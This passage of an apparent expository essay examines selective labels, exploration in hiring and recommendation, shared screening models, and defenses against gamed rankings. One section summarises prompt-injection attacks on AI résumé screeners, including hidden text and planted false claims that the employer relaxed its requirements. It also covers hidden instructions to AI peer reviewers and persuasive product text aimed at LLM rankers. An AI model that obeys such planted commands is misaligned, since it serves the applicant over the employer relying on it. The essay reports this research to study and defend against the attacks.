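When a language model's leaderboard score is too high by luck, new votes gradually correct it, because people keep comparing the model with others. A score that is too low is harder to correct. After a system rejects a candidate, it usually gets no further evidence about them, so it can repeat the same mistake for years.

### Selective labels

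Data have selective labels when they show outcomes only for the candidates a system selected. *The Selective Labels Problem* (Lakkaraju, Kleinberg and colleagues, 2017) illustrates this with bail. The court learns whether a defendant would come back for trial only if the judge releases them, so the records can't show how many jailed defendants would have returned.

Lenders have the same problem, since they never learn whether the people they turned down would have repaid. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) cites research showing that testing a credit model only on approved applicants gives a misleading picture of its accuracy across all applicants. Replacing the system doesn't solve this because, as D'Amour (2025) points out in *Advancing evaluation of AI systems when humans make the decisions*, the data for judging a new system come from the old one.

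Lakkaraju and colleagues proposed a partial solution called contraction, which relies on some judges being more lenient than others. Suppose all judges get a similar mix of cases, and the most lenient releases 90 of 100 defendants while a stricter one releases 70. The court knows which of those 90 missed their court dates. A researcher can use an algorithm to remove the 20 with the highest predicted risk, then compare the remaining 70 with the stricter judge's 70 without guessing what any jailed defendant would have done. If fewer of the algorithm's 70 missed their court dates, the algorithm chose better.

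Contraction is less useful in hiring, where even the most lenient recruiter may reject most applicants. It can test how well an algorithm chooses among applicants whom some recruiter interviewed, but not among those whom every recruiter rejects.

### Three rounds of retraining

Suppose a large company hires 100 network engineers a year from 1,000 applicants. Forty are former ship's technicians who maintained radar and satellite links, and the other 960 have conventional backgrounds. If hired, 70% of the technicians would do well, compared with 60% of the others. But the company has hired only three technicians so far, and one of them did well. Each year its software fills the places from the background with the better record, then retrains on how those hires perform.

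| | Conventional hires on record | Share who did well | Technicians on record | Share who did well |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 200 | 60% | 3 | 33% |
| After year 1 | 300 | 60% | 3 | 33% |
| After year 2 | 400 | 60% | 3 | 33% |
| After year 3 | 500 | 60% | 3 | 33% |

In three years the company has rejected 120 technicians, 84 of whom would have done well. The software predicted that 60% of each year's hires would succeed, and 60% did, so it looks accurate by every check the company can make.

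Some hiring software makes this worse by counting every applicant who wasn't interviewed as someone the company would not have hired, a common approach described in *Hiring as Exploration* (Li, Raymond and Bergman, 2025). In the example, the technicians' recorded success rate would then fall from one in three to one in 43 after the first year and one in 123 after the third, even though the company had not tried any more technicians. The rate for conventional applicants would also fall, but only to about one in ten.

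The trouble started with bad luck, which is common in small samples. Even if 70% of technicians do well, there is a 22% chance that no more than one of the first three will. Good luck does less lasting harm. If all three had done well, the company would have hired more technicians, and their results would have lowered the estimate from 100% toward 70%. Retraining therefore tends to correct estimates that are too high but not those that are too low.

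Valdrighi, Valera and Raimundo (2026), in *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels*, proved that retraining on accepted candidates alone can lead to a model that is as wrong as it can be. In terms of loans, their example has two types of applicant, all of whom would repay, and none of whom games the system or changes in any way. The lender's first model gives a slightly lower score to the type that makes up 90% of applicants, and the lender accepts only the other 10%. The accepted applicants all repay, so retraining widens the gap between the two types' scores as far as the model's settings allow. If the lender had retrained on everyone's outcomes, it would have ended up giving both types the same score.

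Valdrighi and colleagues suggest using rejected applicants' features, which the lender does know. The lender sets upper and lower limits on the chance that each applicant would have repaid, then trains the model for the worst case within those limits. In simulated lending, this worked almost as well as having everyone's outcomes. But if the lender knows nothing about a type of applicant, it can only set the limits at 0% and 100%, which makes the worst-case guarantee weak.

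A more direct remedy is exploration, selecting some candidates partly to learn from their outcomes. If the company had hired ten technicians in the first year, about seven would have done well, and the estimate would have risen to 62%, just above the rate for conventional applicants. If the original estimate of 33% had been right, the trial would have left the company with about three fewer good hires. An auditor might also sample rejected candidates just to measure errors.

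### Songs that start badly

A music recommender also logs no clicks for songs it doesn't show, so their scores stay low and it continues to leave them out. Familiar songs do get plays, and the next version of the model learns from those plays and ranks those songs even higher.

Salganik, Dodds and Watts (2006), in *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market*, tested how much early luck matters when past popularity influences what people choose. They built a website, Music Lab, where 14,341 people could listen to 48 songs by unknown bands and download the ones they liked. Some participants saw only the names of the songs and bands, while others also saw how many times earlier participants had downloaded each song. The researchers split this second group into eight "worlds", each with its own counts starting from zero, so every song had eight chances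 to succeed. They measured a song's quality by its popularity among people who saw no counts.

In the first experiment, the songs appeared in random positions on a grid. In the second, the site listed them in order of downloads, which made it a crude recommender. In both experiments, the gap between popular and unpopular songs was wider in all eight worlds than among people who saw no download counts. A song's success also varied more from world to world than chance differences between listeners could explain. Both effects were stronger in the second experiment. The best songs rarely did badly and the worst rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible.

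The sorted list made the counts more noticeable and also moved popular songs to the top, so the experiment can't show which of these mattered more. It may also understate the danger on a real service, because participants could find all 48 songs on the site, while listeners using a catalog of millions may never see a song that does poorly at first.

*Leading the Herd Astray* describes a follow-up in which 12,207 people used a site where the researchers had reversed the songs' popularity, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, though the best songs eventually recovered. A bad start seems to do the most harm to songs that are good but not among the best.

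### What exploration is worth to a platform

A service that shows more new videos often loses some viewing time at first, because it knows less about who will like them. The benefit comes later, when it has found more good videos to recommend. Ordinary A/B tests, which give a random group of users the new version and compare them with other users, can miss this benefit because both groups share a catalog. If the test group discovers a good video, the service soon recommends it to the other group too.

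Su, Wang and colleagues (2023), in *Long-Term Value of Exploration*, avoided this by splitting the videos as well as the users. For example, 5% of users saw only their own 5% of the catalog. They ran the experiment on a short-video service with billions of users. In one group, the service reserved some slots for new and little-seen videos. A video became ineligible for these slots once it had a set number of positive responses, and the researchers counted only the responses it earned afterward.

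| Positive responses earned without help | Increase in videos reaching this level |
|---|---|
| 100 in 7 days | 119% |
| 1,000 in 7 days | 59% |
| 10,000 in 3 months | 48% |
| 1 million in 3 months | 51% |
| 10 million in 3 months | 54% |

An increase of 50% means the ordinary system produced two successful videos for every three produced under exploration. The gain was as large for the biggest hits as for moderate successes, so the ordinary system had been missing videos with wide appeal as well as niche ones. Part of the gain came from creators, who made more successful videos when the service gave new ones a better chance.

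Splitting a catalog can also affect an experiment's results, because a small slice may contain little that suits a particular viewer. *The Price of Isolation* (2026) found that viewers watched 19% fewer new posts to the end when they could see posts from only 10% of creators instead of 70%. The experiment by Su and colleagues may therefore understate what exploration could achieve with the full catalog.

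Other experiments on large platforms have found gains. *Fresh Content Needs More Attention* (2023) found that reserving slots for new content raised viewing time for small creators by 5.5%, with only a minor effect on short-term engagement. According to *AliBoost* (2025), products launched on Alibaba within the previous 90 days gained more than 50% in views, clicks and sales when the company promoted new items. These totals may include views that came directly from the promotion. *Towards Sustainable Growth* (2026) reported that a search system designed to find promising new products on Taobao raised the value of new products' sales by 5.4%.

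Some ways of exploring help new candidates more than others. *Breaking the Loop* (Ranganathan, Moore and colleagues, 2026) compared six methods on the YouTube Music homepage. Boosting the final scores of new releases had little lasting effect, because the model kept retraining on the results and canceled out the boost. Correcting for a song's position on the page made popular songs less dominant but did not help people discover new music. New releases gained most when the system estimated how uncertain the model was about each song and gave more weight to the uncertain ones, though this reduced engagement or diversity somewhat. Ranganathan and colleagues explain that even an unbiased model may rank a new song low because it has too little evidence for a confident high score.

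A new song with a small natural audience is also at a disadvantage because it is seldom the best guess for any particular listener. Wang, Gao and Bhadury (*Item-centric Exploration for Cold Start Problem*, 2025) therefore start with the new item and look for users it would suit. In live tests at Google, this matched new items to users better and made users more satisfied with them.

### A hiring algorithm that explores

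Li and colleagues applied exploration to job applications, using records from an unnamed Fortune 500 company. The company received 88,666 applications for jobs in consulting, financial analysis and data science between January 2016 and April 2019. Recruiters rejected 95% of applicants based on their online applications, and only one interview in ten led to a hire.

The researchers trained models on the applications from 2016 and 2017, then used the models to choose whom to interview from the 39,947 applications that arrived later, keeping the number of interviews the same as the recruiters had held. They counted an applicant as good if the company would have hired them after an interview. The hiring yield is the share of interviews that lead to a hire.

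The supervised model estimated each applicant's chance of being hired and picked those with the highest estimates. After every 100 applications, it retrained on the outcomes of the applicants it had picked. An earlier draft of the paper, Li, Raymond and Bergman (2021), also tested a version that never retrained.

The exploring model used an upper-confidence-bound (UCB) rule, which ranks applicants by an optimistic estimate of their quality:

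score = estimated chance of a hire + α*B*

*B* = √[(*x* − *x̄*)ᵀ *V*⁻¹ (*x* − *x̄*)], where *V* = Σ (*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)(*x*ⱼ − *x̄*)ᵀ

Here *x* is the applicant's list of features, *x̄* is the average list, and the sum covers the past interviewees in the training data. The exploration bonus, α*B*, is large for applicants who differ from the average in ways that are rare among those interviewees. Li and colleagues set α to 1.96, so the score is roughly the top of a 95% confidence interval.

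Suppose the formula uses a single yes-or-no feature, whether someone has worked at sea, and the data cover 2,500 interviewees. A new applicant who has worked at sea gets a bonus of 0.98 if four of those interviewees had done so, 0.39 if 25 had and 0.19 if 100 had. An applicant who has not worked at sea gets almost no bonus. As the company interviews more people who have worked at sea, the bonus shrinks and the score depends more on their results. With many features, *V* also reflects which ones usually occur together, so an applicant can earn a bonus for an unusual combination of ordinary features.

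The bonus depends on the features the company records. If the application data don't include work at sea, the ship's technician gets no bonus for it, although she may get one for lacking the usual background.

| Method | Hiring yield, published version | Hiring yield, 2021 draft | Black and Hispanic share, published version | Black and Hispanic share, 2021 draft |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human recruiters | 10% | 10% | 9.4% | 10% |
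| Static supervised model | – | 24% | – | 2% |
| Updating supervised model | 32% | 35% | 4.2% | 5% |
| UCB model | 27% | 33% | 24.3% | 24% |

By these estimates, either kind of model would have found more people worth hiring than the recruiters did. But the supervised models would have interviewed far fewer Black and Hispanic applicants, who made up 13% of the pool. The UCB model would have interviewed far more, even though it was not designed to seek diversity.

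Some of that increase came from the UCB model counting race and ethnicity as unusual features, which could cause legal problems. When the researchers removed race, ethnicity and gender from the data, the Black and Hispanic share of the model's picks fell to 14%, still higher than the recruiters' share. They also tried a supervised model whose picks had to match the makeup of the applicant pool. Its hiring yield was only about 10%, which the researchers attribute to having to fill a quota from every 100 applicants, however strong or weak they were.

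### Three ways around the missing outcomes

The hiring yields are estimates, because the company never interviewed most of the applicants the models chose. Li and colleagues tried three ways to deal with this problem.

The simplest comparison covered only people who got an interview. The researchers built a second model to imitate the recruiters, then had it and the UCB model each pick the better half of the interviewees. The company had hired 17% of the people only the UCB model picked, compared with 6% of those only the imitation model picked. This comparison could be unfair to the recruiters, though, if their main skill was keeping out hopeless applicants.

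The second method covers all applicants by giving some interviews more weight than others. Suppose a model would interview 50 theater majors, but recruiters interviewed only five of them, and the company hired two. Each of the five stands for ten people, so the estimate is 20 hires out of 50. The models' yields in the table come from this method. They would be too high if recruiters had picked the five best theater majors using information that isn't in the data. Li and colleagues think this is unlikely, because recruiters never met the applicants and saw little information that the models lacked.

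The third method tests that assumption using the company's random assignment of applications to recruiters. A recruiter at the 75th percentile of leniency passed 50% more applicants than one at the 25th. If recruiters could spot hidden strengths, the few applicants whom strict recruiters passed should have done better in interviews than the many whom lenient recruiters passed, but they did no better.

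Random assignment also made it possible to study people who got an interview only because a lenient recruiter read their application. The company hired an estimated 8.5% of those with high UCB scores and 6.3% of those with low ones. For the supervised model, the figures were 8.5% and 5.6%. Both gaps favor the models, but either could easily be due to chance. They are also much smaller than the gap between 27% and 10%, partly because they compare the upper and lower halves of the scores rather than the very top. The third method therefore supports the claim that recruiters lacked a hidden skill more strongly than the claim that the models would have raised the hiring yield.

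### What exploration costs an employer

An applicant who gets hired may not do the job well. Only 296 of the nearly 49,000 applicants from 2016 and 2017 had performance ratings, too few to train a model on. In a sample of 180 hires with ratings, those whom recruiters were more likely to pick were less likely to get the top rating, while the two models' hiring scores showed no clear relation to getting it. The sample therefore gives no sign that recruiters were accepting a lower hiring yield to find better workers, but it is small and leaves out everyone the company turned down. The models also learned from the company's own hiring decisions, so if its interviewers wrongly rejected unusual applicants, the models would learn to do the same.

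Exploration also takes more interviews per hire. By the published estimates, the company needs 100 interviews to make 27 hires with the UCB model, and about 84 with the supervised model. In return, the company should learn more about unfamiliar applicants, but neither model visibly learned anything during the 16-month test. Both could be retrained only on applicants whom the recruiters had also interviewed, so there was little new data.

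Li and colleagues simulated a steady rise in the quality of one group to compare how the models learn. The UCB model detected the change sooner than the supervised model because it was already interviewing some members of that group. The difference was largest when the supervised model had rarely picked people from the group. Exploration is therefore likely to be more useful when an employer has few records or outdated ones.

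### When many employers use the same screen

If another employer hires a rejected applicant who then does well, the first employer has a chance to learn of its mistake. The medical journals' failure to spot the most cited papers was discovered this way. But this works only if the second selector judges differently, which is less likely under monoculture, where many selectors rely on the same or similar models.

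Suppose ten employers each reject a good candidate half the time. If their mistakes are independent, the chance that all ten reject the same good candidate is about 1 in 1,000. The table shows what happens when they use the same screening method.

| Screens used by the ten employers | Each employer's false rejections | Good candidates rejected by all ten | Average acceptances per good candidate |
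|---|---|---|---|
| All independent | 50% | 0.1% | 5 |
| Five share one, five independent | 50% | 1.6% | 5 |
| Nine share one, one independent | 50% | 25% | 5 |
| All share one | 50% | 50% | 5 |
| All share a more accurate one | 20% | 20% | 8 |

In the first four rows, each employer makes the same number of mistakes, so none could detect the change from its own results. A few independent employers are enough to give most good candidates a chance.

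In *Picking on the Same Person* (2022), Bommasani, Creel and colleagues call this pattern outcome homogenization. They measure it by dividing the share of people whom every system fails by the share expected if the failures were independent. In the example with one shared screen, the ratio is about 500. In their experiments, sharing training data reliably made systems more likely to fail the same people. Sharing a foundation model, a large general-purpose model that developers adapt to particular tasks, had mixed effects that depended on how it was adapted.

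Many employers already use hiring software from the same suppliers. Li and colleagues cite a 2023 report that 60% of Fortune 100 companies worked with one firm, HireVue. Job sites such as LinkedIn and ZipRecruiter use their own software to recommend applicants to many employers, including small ones. But customers of the same supplier may use different models, so these facts don't show how often employers reject the same people.

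Employers that use screening models from different suppliers may still reject the same good candidates. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 language models, using test questions and a résumé-screening task. On one set of questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same answer 60% of the time. Models from the same company tended to make similar mistakes, and so did the larger and more accurate models from different companies. As models improve, each may reject fewer good candidates, but those rejections may overlap more. A shared preference for machine-written text could be one cause of the overlap.

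The experiment by Mu and colleagues showed that language models do not always agree about applicants. But two models that accept very different shares of applicants may rank them in much the same order and differ only in how strict they are.

### When a shared model is more accurate

Employers may reasonably prefer a shared screen if it is more accurate. In the last row of the table, each employer wrongly rejects 20% of good candidates instead of 50%, and a good candidate gets eight acceptances on average instead of five. But a person can take only one job, so the extra acceptances add little for people who already had several. The 20% of good candidates whom the shared screen rejects get no acceptances, although nearly all of them would have found a job with the less accurate independent screens.

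Kleinberg and Raghavan showed in *Algorithmic monoculture and social welfare* (2021) that the employers can lose too. In their model, two employers each hire one person from the same pool, in random order. Each can use its own recruiter or an algorithm that both share. They proved that, under fairly general conditions, the algorithm can be more accurate than the recruiters and the better choice for each employer, whatever the other does. Yet the two employers can make worse hires in total when both use the algorithm than when both use their recruiters.

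Suppose three candidates are worth 3, 2 and 1 to an employer. A recruiter ranks the best one first 57% of the time, and the algorithm 60%. The table shows the average value of each employer's hire, assuming that ranking errors follow the Mallows model, in which larger departures from the true order are less likely.

| | Employer A | Employer B |
|---|---|---|
| Both use their own recruiters | 2.241 | 2.241 |
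| Only A uses the algorithm | 2.277 | 2.229 |
| Both use the algorithm | 2.236 | 2.236 |

Each employer gains by switching to the algorithm, but once both have switched, both are slightly worse off than before. Because they share a ranking, the employer that hires second has to take the second-ranked candidate. If the algorithm ranks the best candidate too low, both employers may miss that person, whereas a separate recruiter might have corrected the mistake.

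The loss in this example is only about 0.2%, and it disappears if the algorithm ranks the best candidate first 61% of the time. A shared model that is much more accurate than recruiters would therefore give employers better hires overall, even if no other employer will hire the candidates it wrongly rejects.

Human recruiters are not fully independent either. At the company that Li and colleagues studied, strict and lenient recruiters seemed to rank applicants in much the same order. Recruiters at different companies may also share prejudices, such as a preference for the same universities. Replacing recruiters with one model would then remove fewer second opinions than the example with ten employers suggests.

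Exploration by a single employer could restore some of those second opinions. Li and colleagues point out that such an employer may find strong applicants whom others overlook, but would face more competition for them if every employer explored in a similar way. That competition would help the applicants who receive an exploration bonus. But if all employers used the same rule and the same data, they would also overlook the same people, unless they made part of the choice at random, for example by drawing lots among nearly equal candidates.

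## Methods for making a ranking harder to game

Raising the cutoff keeps out some fakers but also rejects good candidates who do not fake. Selectors can instead hide the ranking rule, clean up the text a system reads, rely less on features that are easy to fake, limit each rater's influence, check candidates' claims or draw lots. These methods work against different kinds of gaming, and most also reject some good candidates.

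### Keeping the rule secret

A score is hard to fake without knowing what it depends on. In the earlier example of 1,000 applicants, a cutoff of 60 lets in 120 unqualified people if 80% fake. If secrecy reduces the share of fakers to 20%, that number falls to 30, and the selector doesn't have to reject any good applicants.

Secrecy helps less when places are limited. If there are 400 places and a share *p* of applicants know how to fake, the number of good applicants who lose their places to unqualified fakers is 150 × *p* × (1 − *p*). That number is 24 when either 20% or 80% know, and peaks at about 38 when half know. It is zero when everyone knows, because the order then stays the same. Honest applicants can therefore be worse off when only some applicants know the rule than when it is public.

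Secret ranking rules leak because candidates experiment and compare notes. Björkegren, Blumenstock and Knight (2020), in *Manipulation-Proof Machine Learning*, found more than 50,000 websites containing the phrase "hack your credit score". They also cite a survey in Kenya and Tanzania in which qualifying for a larger loan was one of the top five reasons for saving money in a digital account. Secrecy can also conflict with European data-protection rules, which entitle people to meaningful information about how automated systems reach decisions.

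In *Manipulation-Robust Prediction* (2025), the same researchers measured how disclosing a rule affects its performance. They built a smartphone app that recorded how people in Kenya used their phones, then offered up to 1,000 shillings to participants whom the app classified as, for example, high earners. They randomly varied how much participants knew about the classification rule. Disclosing a standard rule reduced its performance by 23%, while disclosing a rule designed with gaming in mind reduced it by only 9.3%. Both estimates are imprecise, but they suggest that selectors have less need to keep a rule secret if it is designed with gaming in mind.

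Secrecy also leads to false rejections when good candidates leave out facts that would have counted. The ship's technician may not mention that she set up computer networks on board if she doesn't know the employer wants networking experience. An applicant with a friend at the company would know to mention such experience.

### Cleaning the text that a model reads

The simplest defense against hidden text is to give the model only what a person would see. Mu and colleagues recommend converting résumés to plain text, removing anything invisible or off the page, and keeping the original for later checks. For a PDF, software can read a picture of each page, as one of the hireEZ detectors did. These methods don't detect false claims in visible text.

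A system that deletes hidden text and scores the rest should cause few false rejections, because an honest applicant whose template contains an invisible watermark loses nothing. Rejecting the applicant is riskier, because good candidates may hide text too. A theoretical paper on peer review, *Can Author Manipulation of AI Referees be Welfare Improving?*, finds that when the chance of detection is moderate, only authors with weak papers plant hidden instructions, so getting caught is a sign of a weak paper. That inference would be less safe where the chance of detection is so low that authors with good papers plant them too.

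Another defense is to put the employer's instructions and the candidate's text in separate, clearly marked fields and train the model to treat any command in a résumé as material to assess. A warning alone is not enough. When Mu and colleagues told the model to reject cheats, the success rate of their strongest attack, a false claim that the employer had relaxed the requirements, fell only from 80.9% to 80.7%. Extra training lowered the rate to 54.6%, and combining it with the warning lowered it to 41.1%, but all three options also led the model to reject many untampered applications, as described earlier.

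Neither approach stops fluent sales talk, which is visible and contains no commands. Yu, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *SCI-Defense*, use a language model to score each product description from 0 to 1 on five persuasive devices:

- appeals to authority
- claims of popularity
- urgency
- attacks on rivals
- a guided story that ends in a recommendation

In practice, a score of 0.8 on any one device is enough to flag an item. Two simpler checks test for near-nonsense strings and exaggerated relevance to the shopper's request. The system moves flagged items to the bottom of the ranking and records the reason so sellers can appeal.

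The researchers tested SCI-Defense on 1,152 texts produced with CORE, the optimization method that Jin and colleagues developed. It caught 90% of the texts written as step-by-step reasoning and 96% of those written as customer reviews. It also flagged 1.2% of honest texts. On a smaller set, paraphrasing every description or cutting it to 500 characters stopped about as many attacks as SCI-Defense but did more harm to honest sellers. Paraphrasing pushed 4.0% of their items out of the top three and shortening pushed out 4.5%, compared with 0.6% for SCI-Defense.

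SCI-Defense detects persuasion, which is not the same as dishonesty. It flagged only about 3% of descriptions with made-up statistics and fewer than 1% of those claiming that a product suited every possible use. Suppose a store has 1,000 listings and 50 of them are manipulative. If all 50 use CORE, the filter would catch about 46 and also flag about 11 honest listings. If the 50 invent statistics instead, it would catch one or two and still flag the same 11. (The judge that Nimase and colleagues tested would flag 57 honest listings in a store like this.)

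Honest sellers who cite real evidence may be the most likely to be wrongly flagged. When Yu and colleagues removed appeals to authority from the list of devices, the false-alarm rate fell from 1.2% to 0.5% and the filter caught just as many CORE texts. More than half of the false alarms therefore depended on certifications, endorsements and similar claims, some of which were probably true. An unknown brand has more reason than a famous one to mention a real laboratory result.

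The test may also have been too easy, because the same model, GPT-4o mini, wrote the attacks, ranked the products and judged the descriptions. At least one author is affiliated with TopCited.ai, a company that already uses the system. Yu and colleagues acknowledge that platforms still need to check facts.

### Giving less weight to features that are easy to fake

Frankel and Kartik (2019), in *Improving Information from Manipulable Data*, show that a selector should rely less on data that candidates can manipulate, even less than the data themselves seem to justify. Take a search engine that wants to score websites by their relevance, η. Site owners also differ in their skill at search optimization, γ. If the search engine gives its data a weight of β, it observes

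*x* = η + *m*βγ

where *m* measures how easy the data are to manipulate. A higher weight makes gaming more worthwhile, so owners do more of it.

The site's score is β*x* plus a constant that corrects for the average amount of gaming. Suppose *m* is 1, relevance and gaming skill are unrelated, and both have a standard deviation of 1. The average squared error of the score is then

(1 − β)² + β⁴

The first term is the error from underweighting real differences in relevance. The second is the error from rewarding skill at gaming. A weight of 1 would be perfect if nobody gamed, but with gaming it gives an error of 1, the same as ignoring the data.

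A search engine that starts with a weight of 1 and retrains each time owners respond would move to 0.5, then 0.8, then 0.61, and eventually settle at 0.68, where the error is 0.32. The best weight is 0.59, with an error of 0.29.

At a weight of 0.68, the search engine makes the best use of the data it receives, so lowering the weight slightly wastes very little information. Lowering it also discourages gaming, which makes the data noticeably better. The gain outweighs the loss until the weight reaches 0.59.

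It is hard to keep the weight this low. Once owners game less, the data would justify a weight of 0.74, but raising it would bring the gaming back. Competition makes raising it more tempting, because a bank that deliberately underuses credit scores is at a disadvantage to banks that don't. The result assumes that skill at gaming is not itself a merit. It can reverse if, for example, a college cares enough about the ability to prepare for tests.

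Multiplying every score by 0.59 does not change anyone's rank. A lower weight therefore matters only when higher scores bring larger rewards, such as more credit, or when the selector combines several features and can shift weight to those harder to fake.

Björkegren and colleagues tested the second approach in Kenya. They first paid participants to change their phone habits, to find out how hard each habit was to fake. Outgoing messages were easier to change than incoming ones, and the average length of calls was easier to change than how much their length varied. When people had a reason to game the rules, rules that accounted for these differences were more accurate than rules from LASSO, a standard method that drops weak predictors. LASSO can make gaming worse by keeping a strong predictor that is easy to fake and dropping a weaker one that isn't. This is one of the few experiments to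 test such rules on real people with money at stake, but it did not involve loans. A selector would also have to run similar experiments to learn what its own candidates can fake.

Giving less weight to features that are easy to fake can reject candidates whose merits appear mainly in those features. Suppose the ship's technician scores 0, the average, on conventional qualifications and 3 on her cover letter. With equal weights, her total is 1.5, which passes a cutoff of 1. If the employer reduces the letter's weight to 20% because chatbots can write good letters, her total falls to 0.6 and the employer rejects her, although everything in her letter was true.

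### Limiting each rater's influence

When other people's ratings determine a score, a selector can limit how far each rater can move it, for example by using the median (the middle rating) instead of the mean. If ten people give a film 4 stars and three fake accounts give it 1, the mean falls to 3.3 but the median stays at 4. The median works well as long as honest raters are the majority, so it fails for a new film with two honest ratings and three fake ones.

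Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues (2022), in *Robust Sparse Voting*, propose a median that starts from a neutral score and moves only as evidence accumulates. The score is the value *z* that minimizes

*z*²/(2*L*) + Σ|*z* − θₙ|

where θₙ is each person's rating, measured from the neutral point. The second part alone would give the ordinary median. The first part pulls the score toward neutral, and the researchers proved that it prevents any one person from moving the score by more than *L*. The table treats 3 stars as neutral and sets *L* at 0.1.

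| Ratings | Mean | Median | Limited median |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten 4s | 4.0 | 4.0 | 4.0 |
| Ten 4s and three fake 1s | 3.3 | 4.0 | 3.7 |
| Two 5s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 3.2 |
| Two 5s and three fake 1s | 2.6 | 1.0 | 2.9 |
| Twenty 5s | 5.0 | 5.0 | 5.0 |

The third row shows the harm to good candidates. An excellent film with two ratings scores lower than a decent one with ten, and needs 20 perfect ratings to reach 5 stars.

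Tournesol, a nonprofit project in which volunteers compare YouTube videos to decide which should be recommended more often, limits how far a few people can raise a video's score. *Solidago* (2022) describes settings under which a video needs a score of 20 to be recommended, but two people can raise it only to 19.6. Even a very good video therefore can't be recommended until at least three people have rated it. A platform could miss fewer good videos by asking people to rate videos that have few ratings.

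The method also assumes that each person has only one account. Three fake accounts can move a score by 0.3 stars, and 20 can move it by 2 stars. The full voting system also adjusts for harsh and generous raters. Its tests used simulated malicious voters, so they do not show how it would perform against people who study the rule and adapt.

### Requiring agreement between opposing camps

In Community Notes, a program on the social network X, volunteers write short notes that add context to misleading posts, and other volunteers rate them. X shows a note to everyone only if raters who usually disagree with each other find it helpful, so a large number of favorable ratings from one side is not enough.

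Truong, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Community Notes are Vulnerable to Rater Bias and Manipulation*, explain the core of the rule. A rating is 1 for helpful, 0.5 for somewhat helpful and 0 for not helpful. The algorithm predicts the rating that person *u* gives note *n* as

μ + *i*ᵤ + *i*ₙ + *f*ᵤ*f*ₙ

Here μ is the general tendency to rate notes as helpful, *i*ᵤ is the rater's leniency and *i*ₙ is the note's helpfulness. The last term represents political or other divisions, and is positive when the rater and the note lean the same way. The algorithm finds the values that best fit all the ratings. Under the basic rule, it publishes a note if *i*ₙ is above 0.4 and *f*ₙ, the note's lean, is between −0.5 and 0.5.

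Suppose μ is 0.17, the raters are neither lenient nor harsh, and the two camps have *f*ᵤ values of 0.5 and −0.5. If both camps give a note an average rating of 0.8, its helpfulness is 0.63 and its lean is 0, so X publishes it. If one camp always rates it 1 and the other always rates it 0, the values that fit are a helpfulness of 0.33 and a lean of 1. The note fails both tests, even if nine-tenths of its raters come from the camp that likes it. (This leaves out a penalty on large values, which makes the algorithm attribute ratings to political lean where it can.)

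The rule keeps out notes that only one side likes, but it also leaves most notes unseen. Chuai, Lenzini and Pröllochs (2026), in *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X*, found that X displayed only 10% of 437,396 notes written between late 2022 and mid-2024, and that 30% of the displayed notes later disappeared. Many unpublished notes may have been wrong or unnecessary, so these figures don't measure how often the rule rejects good notes. Truong and colleagues cite a study that gives a more direct estimate. Among misleading posts that had an accurate note, X never showed the note on 74%.

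Some notes fail because too few people rate them. According to *Timeliness, Consensus, and Composition of the Crowd* (2025), 88.5% of notes stayed at "needs more ratings", and some of these received fewer than the required five. Others are accurate but concern subjects on which the two camps rarely agree. *Community Moderation and the New Epistemology of Fact Checking on Social Media* (2025) warns that the rule can block corrections of politically sensitive claims even when the evidence is clear.

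Truong and colleagues ran the actual algorithm on simulated ratings, so they knew which notes were helpful. When every rater rated every note, the algorithm rejected only 1.3% of the helpful ones. With a realistic number of ratings, it rejected more than 40% in most conditions. The simulated notes and raters also differed in other ways between the two tests, but a shortage of ratings probably explains much of the increase.

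In the simulations, a minority of raters could also game the rule. When about 20% of raters deliberately marked down helpful notes from one side, the algorithm published none of those notes, while notes from the other side were unaffected. If honest raters were already polarized or mostly rated their own side's notes, as few as 5% could block nearly all the targeted notes. The algorithm filters out raters who often disagree with its decisions, but a large enough group can change those decisions and so avoid being removed.

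Evidence from the real system is harder to interpret. Chuai and colleagues found that once a note appeared, people whose views opposed the author's gave it more negative ratings, which helped cause some notes to disappear. These ratings could have come from a coordinated campaign or from people who had just seen the note and disagreed with it.

Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues (2026) suggest limiting how much each person's activity can count in Community Notes. In *Hyperactive Minority Alters the Stability of Community Notes*, they reran the algorithm without the ten most active of about 1.3 million raters, which hid 4,587 of 152,565 published notes, or 3%. The most active raters were also more partisan than the rest. But those ten people may have done a great deal of honest work, and removing their ratings also leaves less evidence about each note. The result shows how much the system depends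 on a few people, not that they are gaming it. Limiting their influence could also make the shortage of ratings worse unless other people rate more notes.

### Rules that prevent people from helping themselves

Researchers who review one another's papers can improve their own chances by marking down a rival. A selection rule is impartial if nobody can affect their own selection by changing how they judge others. Noga Alon and co-authors studied such rules in *Sum of Us* (2011). In their setting, each member of a group nominates other members, and the aim is to choose those with the most nominations.

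The partition method randomly divides the group into two halves, and each half chooses winners from the other. Suppose 100 researchers compete for 20 grants. The 50 in group A judge only the 50 in group B and choose ten of them, while group B does the same for group A. Researchers can't improve their own chances by marking down the people they judge, because they compete only with others in their own half.

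The method rejects some good candidates when the best are split unevenly between the halves. If each half has 10 places and 12 of the best 20 researchers are in group A, two of them must lose to weaker people in group B, even if everyone judges perfectly. With random halves of this size, uneven splits exclude between one and two of the best 20 on average. A selector can reduce this loss by letting the number of places in each half vary, provided that no one's judgments affect how many places their own half receives.

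The loss can be larger when there is only one winner. In the simplest version, group A chooses one winner from group B. The most popular person has a 50% chance of being in group B, and on average half of that person's supporters are in group A. The winner therefore has, on average, at least a quarter as many nominations as the most popular person.

An impartial rule, under which people's nominations can't affect their own chances of winning, needs some randomness to guarantee a good choice. Suppose Ann and Bob can each nominate the other for one prize. If only one of them is nominated, a sensible rule gives that person the prize. If both are nominated and the rule picks one without using chance, the loser could have won by not nominating the other. Alon and co-authors proved that, in general, no impartial rule without chance can guarantee even a small fraction of the best possible number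 of nominations.

Impartial rules do not stop people from favoring friends in the other half, trading favors, or presenting a paper misleadingly. Their guarantees are mathematical, so they hold whenever the assumptions do, but they cover only one motive for judging dishonestly.

### Checking claims and testing ability

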